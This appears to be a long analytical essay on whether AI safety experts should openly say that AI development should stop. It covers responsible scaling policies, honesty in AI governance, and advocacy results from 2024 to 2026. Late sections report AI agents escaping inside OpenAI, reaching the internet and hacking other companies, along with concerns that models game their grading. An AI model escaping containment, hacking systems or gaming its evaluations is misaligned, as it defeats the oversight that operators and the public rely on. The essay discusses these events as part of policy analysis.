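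Karnofsky's post meets nearly all of Conjecture's demand. But it refers to a world run by misaligned AI, which need not be one in which everybody dies, and Conjecture had wanted a press release from Open Philanthropy, not a personal post. One commenter asked Karnofsky to put something similar at the top of ARC Evals' page about RSPs, where people learning about the policy would see it. Karnofsky shared some of Conjecture's worry, writing that his lack of active advocacy "could be confused with opposition to outcomes I actually support".

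His financial interest gives more reason to doubt his support for RSPs than his view that a worldwide pause would be ideal. A pause would probably have cost his family money, while RSPs let Anthropic keep building.

The two posts support Leahy and Alfour's claim that some prominent backers of RSPs would have stopped AI development in an ideal world, but they do not show that Christiano or Karnofsky had lied about it. Leahy and Alfour had also written that most people "just fumble" when challenged, but a LessWrong commenter strongly predicted that Christiano, ARC Evals and Open Philanthropy would have reasonable answers, and suspected that Leahy and Alfour had mixed them up with other people. The commenter was right about Christiano and Karnofsky.

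### Stating an ideal without campaigning for it

Some people who agreed that a pause would be ideal objected to requiring experts to say so. One reader of Christiano's post wanted his sentence about a global pause "shouted from the rooftops". Evan Hubinger, who had defended RSPs as the best route to a pause, called this the kind of purity test that had hurt many causes by forcing scientists to endorse the most extreme policy. He compared it to making climate scientists say that ending capitalism would solve climate change. He argued that even if this were true, saying it would not help them, because there are much more effective ways to address the problem than starting a revolution.

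Joe Collman replied that one can say a policy would work without endorsing it. An expert can say in the same statement that a pause would solve the problem and that some other policy has the best chance in practice. He also disliked the comparison of a pause to a revolution, since a pause means declining to make a radical change to society. When a commenter answered that this was a lot of nuance for the general public, Collman conceded that the point didn't have to be shouted from the rooftops or put on bumper stickers. But he wanted it in every detailed policy statement, including ARC Evals' post and every RSP whose authors agreed with it.

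Collman's version holds up against the objection because a policy document has room for the caveats that a slogan leaves out, and its readers are the people the essay was worried about. Hubinger made the same comparison with climate change in the essay's thread, then wrote, "I would absolutely press that button", about a button that would stop all AGI progress for 50 years. He thought it unimportant to get everybody to say such things, but he was able to say it in one sentence.

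A later commenter separated two reasons for not supporting a pause. An expert might think a pause would be a great policy but is unlikely to happen, or might think that governments would carry it out badly and do harm. The commenter wrote that campaigners such as Yudkowsky objected only to people who thought a pause would be a great policy but kept quiet because it was unlikely to happen. Karnofsky had both reasons, which is partly why he needed a whole post to explain his position.

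Silence can also make a policy less feasible. The commenter who had listed odds of doom under the essay said that if they ran the United States, they would mostly pursue standards like RSPs, because strong international coordination was lacking. Another reader pointed out that an American leader would be very well placed to seek that coordination, and "you definitely can't get it if you don't even try".

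The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a middle position in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies*. He thought that hiding a belief or misleading people was not the same as lying, and that someone who sometimes hid a belief could still be trustworthy. But he agreed that constantly urging people to be reasonable, and calling anything that might save humanity "extreme", was a very bad strategy even in the short term. One of his readers had often heard from people in AI governance that the pragmatists secretly supported strong regulation and would say so when the time was right. The reader thought that time had come, since Hinton and Bengio were already warning of extinction. The reader also asked how anyone could confidently call a global cap on computing power infeasible when governments had so little experience of technologies that might end humanity.

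### Quoting company heads against themselves

Another objection was that campaigners were punishing the candour they asked for. Dario Amodei had publicly given a figure for the risk of catastrophe, and Conjecture's campaign then used his words against RSPs. A LessWrong commenter argued that this gave company heads a reason to be less clear about the danger and made good RSPs from other companies less likely.

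One person replied that executives who are putting the whole world at risk owe it the truth, "no matter the consequences", and that the public has no duty to make honesty comfortable for them. The objector answered with a motto from a former job at Google, "hope is not a strategy", and said that outside campaigners exist to give companies better incentives. Someone else pointed out that holding leaders to a standard of honesty is itself an incentive. Both sides have a point. Executives should answer truthfully even if opponents will quote them, but they will probably do so less often if opponents misquote them.

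Another commenter, whose employer received money from Open Philanthropy, complained that ControlAI had misrepresented Amodei's views. The banner on its X account pictured him with the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." Amodei had given a range of 10 to 25 per cent, and for a civilisation-scale catastrophe rather than extinction. The commenter suggested "one in six" and "global catastrophe" as a fairer short version. By the essay's definition the banner was a lie, since it would predictably mislead people about what Amodei believed.

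The same commenter objected to ControlAI's claim that RSPs like Anthropic's let a company opt out if it thinks a rival may win the race. Anthropic's policy mentioned loosening its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. ControlAI's wording better described the exit clause in ARC Evals' general scheme, though that clause also had conditions.

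One member of the campaign defended it, saying they had heard doubts about Conjecture's honesty before joining and had watched for signs of deception. They found that Andrea Miotti and the team constantly asked whether their statements were true and whether they believed them. They also said that nobody else at Conjecture had real influence over the campaign, except by persuading Miotti. They had often seen other people in Washington strategically withhold information or deliberately frame things in a misleading way. This is decent evidence that the campaigners meant to be honest, but it does not make the banner accurate.

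### Explaining extinction to officials

Olivia Jimenez, a former Conjecture employee who discussed the essay with Oliver Habryka in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, found extinction hard to bring up with officials because so many steps lay between it and the policies she was recommending. She was often tempted to mention it briefly and then talk about things that were true and easier to explain, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

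Jimenez saw that this could mislead people about what she thought mattered most. She also worried about tone. AI governance people often said that AI had immense potential and immense risks, and that governments should balance innovation and safety. She would not call this lying, but it did not sound like someone who thinks everybody might die. Officials might mention catastrophic risk in a press release without taking a 10 per cent chance of doom seriously. She wondered whether to open meetings by saying she was deeply worried about humanity going extinct within a decade, though she knew sounding grave sometimes gets people "laughed out of rooms".

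Habryka sympathised with people who found it hard to explain themselves, because he had the same difficulty with contractors and donors. He had much less sympathy for people who asked friends to hide their connections to the AI safety community. He also criticised an answer that Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, had given at a Senate hearing. Senator Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Matheny said he didn't know, called it a really difficult question, and recommended third-party testing and controls on where computing power goes. Habryka thought this answer did not reflect what Matheny believed. He was unsure whether to call it a lie, but it did not feel honest to him.

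A commenter thought it "a bit of a stretch" to call "I don't know" lying, and that seems right. Nobody knew when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and Habryka was relying on his own impression of Matheny's beliefs. But someone can be uncertain about a risk and still think it is large, and Matheny had missed an easy chance to say whether he thought so.

Another commenter proposed an "onion test" for such conversations. Speakers need not emphasise their strangest beliefs, but a listener who later learned all of a speaker's views should not be surprised. An adviser could spend most of a meeting on biological weapons and still pass, provided they mentioned that they had larger worries and would explain them if asked.

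Habryka also favored openness because of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in a huge fraud in late 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had lobbied hard in Washington and had been a leading donor to effective altruism, the movement to which many AI safety people belonged. Habryka thought this gave the public good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. He feared a reaction like McCarthyism if officials discovered a close-knit group that had gained influence while hiding its ties. One reader doubted that trust mattered so much in policy, where people rarely assume their opponents are acting in good faith.

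### Conjecture's own conduct

Habryka and Jimenez agreed with much of the essay but thought Conjecture was a poor messenger. Jimenez, who had worked there for about half a year, said that Conjecture often left out information knowing this would mislead. She also said it was adversarial partly because people reveal more of their beliefs when on the defensive. She had raised her concerns at length before leaving, and Conjecture gave her plenty of room to do so but did not resolve them.

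Habryka published most of an email he had sent to Yudkowsky in April 2023. In it, he wrote that someone had told him a senior Conjecture employee had said the company had no plan to make money, because AGI would arrive before investors noticed. Habryka's source suspected that the employee had not been serious, since Conjecture did have a product.

In another case, which Habryka knew more closely, he said Leahy had sought money for EleutherAI from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on large-scale risks. The fund declined because the work looked mostly like capabilities research. Habryka said Leahy then told people that Open Philanthropy had turned EleutherAI down because it would not fund early-stage alignment research, although Open Philanthropy had never considered such a grant. Habryka wrote that none of his examples were "super bad", but that they made him wary of Conjecture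 as a public face for AI alignment.

His last example is the most relevant to the essay. In 2022, Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote a LessWrong post about common misconceptions of the company. One reply rewrote the post as a defence of a tobacco company. Alfour asked LessWrong to delete some of the critical comments. According to Habryka, Alfour argued that such public criticism made diplomacy with OpenAI harder, and people at Conjecture said it would interfere with their inside-game plans. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different story from people at Conjecture, and in her experience Conjecture mostly played the outside game.

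In his dialogue with Habryka, Alfour said that people should be free to criticise OpenAI in their own posts, but that a forum should not invite someone and then treat them in a way that would have kept them from coming. He had mainly wanted the insults removed. He had not seen this request as unusual, because LessWrong let some authors moderate the comments under their posts, and he had taken Habryka's refusal to mean that snark was acceptable when aimed at OpenAI. Habryka replied that the comments they were discussing contained real criticism, and that Hilton had not wanted them taken down. Alfour accepted that he had misread the forum's rules.

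Alfour attributes the request to hospitality and Habryka attributes it to diplomacy, though both motives may have played a part. Asking a moderator to remove other people's criticism differs from hiding one's own view. But if Habryka's account is right, Conjecture tried to limit public candour for the sake of good relations with an AI company, which is close to what Leahy and Alfour later condemned in others.

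That would not make their norm wrong, but it matters for their evidence, because readers have only their account of what people told them in private.

Jimenez thought governance people needed to hear the essay's argument, but wished someone else had made it less aggressively. She was also disappointed that most people who replied complained about Conjecture's manner, and few discussed whether they should be more open about how worried they were. She admitted that the aggressive manner had got people talking.

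## What happened when people spoke openly, 2024 to 2026

Leahy and Alfour's claim that candour works better than tact implies that if experts who want a stop say so, other people should find it easier to agree, and governments should go further than they would for a milder request. Nobody tested this in an experiment, but over the next three years several groups and a few individuals did speak more bluntly, and some of them tallied the results.

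### Telling lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI kept the most detailed count. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes its meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, first looked for politicians with an interest in AI. That was slow, so the campaign began writing to lawmakers cold and following up persistently. It asked the lawmakers it met to support a public statement on extinction risk and regulation. One in three did, although people had warned ControlAI that lawmakers would never back such strong wording.

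Between 80 and 85 per cent of these politicians knew little about AI beyond occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. So the result shows that talking about extinction did not expose the campaigners to ridicule, as some in 2023 had feared it would. It is weaker evidence of how firmly the new supporters held their view, since many had first heard the case from a campaigner in a 45-minute briefing.

García Martínez, an adviser, opened by handing the politician the one-sentence statement of 2023 to read, along with its list of signers. A stranger from a campaign group lacked the authority to open with the claim that AI might kill everyone. Although the statement committed its signers to no policy, it made the subject much easier for an unknown person to raise one to three years later. This gives some support to the idea that each prominent person who speaks openly makes it easier for the next to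 do so.

The campaign had grown to 125 signers by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza (2026) in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three advisers did the outreach. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign before their meeting, 48.5 per cent signed afterwards. Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 backers that July.

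Half of 160 is 80, so about 40 of the signers probably signed by email or before a meeting began. lgonza credits only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Some of the others may have followed colleagues, which is how Leahy and Alfour expected candour to spread, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The post discloses this and compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year, and ControlAI recruited roughly twice as many. That is impressive for so small a team. But the other campaigns were about subjects like climate change and the European Union, and none of them took a softer line on AI. ControlAI's persistence might have worked just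 as well for a milder message.

The statement is also milder than the briefings. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It calls for Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. People can sign it without thinking extinction is likely or wanting anyone to stop development. ControlAI says openly that it wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Still, seeking signatures for a feasible request first looks much like the practical politics that the essay criticised.

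*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in Britain. That is not far short of the 93 people at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, although the two groups may not be the same people. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

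The letter also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that he would use the presidency to seek a compact on keeping humans in control of AI. It is unclear whether the letter had anything to do with this. Ministers were also hearing from other people, and lgonza found at least 530 documented ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI.

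Results abroad are more limited. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports briefing over 135 Canadian lawmakers almost single-handedly since July 2025, with more than 40 now publicly supporting ControlAI's Canadian statement. For the United States, where Leahy runs the work, ControlAI lists over 100 briefings of members of Congress and staff and 195,000 messages from constituents, but gives no count of supporters. In its report on 2025, ControlAI (2026) wrote that it had "proven" that engaging democratic institutions directly on extinction risk works. It had shown only that many politicians will publicly add their names, which is an early step towards a ban and asks fairly little of them.

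### MIRI's bet on bluntness

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar choice earlier and went further. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and to save credibility by not seeming weird. MIRI declined because it thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would motivate governments to do something so drastic. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

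MIRI also wrote that many people at more pragmatic organisations agreed with it in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public. This supports what Leahy and Alfour said they had heard, though MIRI did not name or count these people either.

A year later Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025) that the approach was working. He believed that listeners pick up on shame, so a speaker who treats the danger as an embarrassing opinion teaches others to see it that way. He described a dinner where he urged the guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest suggestion anyone made was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

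Soares's better evidence came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares was open about the filtering in this evidence. Cold emails to celebrities mostly failed, and most AI workers and elected officials declined to comment. Members of Congress who praised the book privately would not yet do so in public. Their reluctance fits the essay's picture of people waiting for one another to speak, though politicians have many reasons to avoid endorsing a book with that title.

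Soares also disagreed with a friend about SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required AI companies, roughly, to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write the bill, concluded that a slightly milder version might have survived, while Soares concluded that its mildness had hurt it. He thought politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of a young industry, since people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He admitted that the episode was consistent with both theories.

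The endorsements shifted the friend somewhat, but Soares fairly reports a caveat, which is that even if speaking with courage worked in 2025, this does not show that it would have worked in 2023. The caveat matters for judging the people whom Leahy and Alfour accused, because they had to decide how openly to speak before most politicians had seen what later systems could do.

### What message tests found

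Survey experiments, unlike campaigners' own tallies, can show how the same audience would have reacted to a different message. Their results are discouraging for anyone who wants to lead with extinction.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest and social movements, ran a larger, preregistered British trial. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of any harm, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew only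 about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London that February, also according to the post.

Another worry about candour is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as reproducing social biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three preregistered online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that found no such distraction. A message about extinction may mobilise fewer people than one about jobs, but it does not seem to make people care less about jobs.

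Neither result is a reason for an honest expert to keep quiet. An expert can start with what listeners already care about and still tell them the worst. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends roughly that order. In July and August 2026, the firm ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The story that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. The focus groups had no random assignment, so they are weaker evidence than the British trial. But the sequence would pass the "onion test", because a listener who heard all of it would not later be shocked by the speaker's beliefs.

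The studies also leave the essay's main question open. Leahy and Alfour cared most about what experts tell officials and what happens once many experts say it, which cannot be tested by having people read one passage alone at a computer. A direct test would have officials hear the same expert recommend the same policy, with and without a statement of what the expert would ideally do. The studies' results suggest that talking bluntly about extinction is a poor way to get people to protest and possibly a decent way to win a legislator's support. If so, ControlAI's signatures are compatible with its critics' surveys.

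### Insiders speak up

By autumn 2026, several people close to the leading companies were making the kind of statements the essay had called for. In October, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (Nichols, 2026) reported that Christiano, whose silence the essay had criticised as the most conspicuous, described the period as a "dangerous moment" and thought humanity might struggle to prevail against rogue AI systems. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He feared that training rewards models for scoring well instead of helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

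Christiano had already spoken openly in 2023, when he published his ideal policy. Since then, he had changed his mind about how near the danger was.

In September, Evan Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead, gave a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He judged the risk from current models to be low. The essay had asked safety staff at AI companies to state almost exactly that figure in public. It had also asked them to say that development should stop, and giving a risk estimate alone does not meet that request.

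The statement that drew the most attention came from Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old researcher. He resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, describes a huge reaction online and a "freakout on Capitol Hill". Coxon had a Wikipedia article the next day. He pointed out that he had left before any of his shares vested, so he would not profit if his warning made Anthropic look more powerful and raised its value.

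It is unclear whether this was the spread of candour that Leahy and Alfour had predicted. They had expected large organisations to go first and individuals to follow, but Coxon went alone, and his warning still spread more widely than most institutional statements had. Officials and journalists may have been ready to listen by then, partly because others had spoken before him, or they may have listened because the events of that summer had frightened them.

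*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary, lists what had happened since publication. By March, Anthropic had a model that could hack at the level of a nation state. In May, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies, which OpenAI began to admit only at the end of that month. The book had been an instant bestseller, and a congressman had held it up in the chamber in January, but these incidents probably did at least as much to make Washington listen to Coxon.

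The dates partly separate the effect of speaking openly from the effect of the incidents. ControlAI had more than 110 British supporters by January 2026 and 125 by early May, so the campaign had won nearly all of them before the public knew of any escaped agents. Some members of the American Congress were also worried before then. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes an April roundtable at which members aired fears ranging from leaks of government data and fake pornography to outright destruction. Speaking openly therefore seems to have won support in Britain before the incidents, while the wave of attention in September owed a great deal to events. AI was also progressing throughout, and comparing dates cannot separate out the effect of that progress.

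### Anthropic's promise to pause

The essay also charged that RSPs were a form of safety-washing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause from its own policy. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Hubinger's defence of RSPs as "pauses done right" held up poorly. It relied on governments turning the companies' promises into law before those promises became hard to keep. By November 2026, the US Congress was still considering its bills, and the company that had published the first RSP had withdrawn the promise that made it resemble a pause. Miotti and Wasil were right to object that nobody could enforce such promises.

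Anthropic may have been sincere in 2023, since a company can mean a promise and still abandon it when rivals catch up or circumstances change. But safety-washing is about the impression risky development makes on other people. An official who delayed legislation because the leading companies had promised to stop in time would have made a mistake, whatever Anthropic intended. Christiano and Karnofsky had warned that voluntary policies were not enough, so the reversal counts less against them than against anyone who praised RSPs without that warning.

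Then, on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. In 2023 he had said that pausing did not make much sense to him. The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow down without a law requiring it, which some critics had doubted. It was not an example of an RSP working, because no test result triggered it and Anthropic could end it whenever it liked. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

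Anthropic also held back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. This is closer to the original idea that developers who cannot prevent misuse must not deploy their models. But it limits only who can use a model, while Leahy and Alfour wanted restrictions on building them.

### More worry, and still no stop

By the end of 2026 a politician could discuss extinction from AI without seeming strange. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. An AI model did the first grading. Amram then checked nearly all the senators by hand but fewer of the House members, so the House figure is rougher. Catastrophic risk is also a broader category than extinction risk. Still, much had changed since December 2024, when ControlAI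 began approaching British politicians. By lgonza's account, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI at that time.

Policy moved much less. ethanelasky (2026) surveyed federal AI bills in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* and found most of them more modest than pausing or even pacing development. The exception was a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. The British government had rejected Sobel's bill. In lgonza's comparison of campaigns, Friends of the Earth had won a binding climate law within three and a half years of starting. ControlAI's British campaign had not won a law after two years, but it had begun with a far less familiar subject.

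Leahy and Alfour could reply that people started speaking openly late, that not everyone did, and that their forecast was about what would happen if nearly everyone who wanted a stop said so. That may be true, but it makes the forecast hard to refute. A sceptic could reply that AI progressed faster during three years of plainer speech than ever before, and that companies kept building while their own staff put the odds of disaster at 10% or more. This does not show that candour failed, since nobody knows how much less governments would have done if everyone had stayed discreet.

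AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June. It found that 56 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, and 86 per cent favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Given a choice between an outright ban and no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. But when pollsters offered a different approach as the alternative to a ban on more powerful AI, only 21 per cent chose the ban. Most of these voters already wanted binding oversight, but an expert who openly calls for a halt would be asking them to go further.
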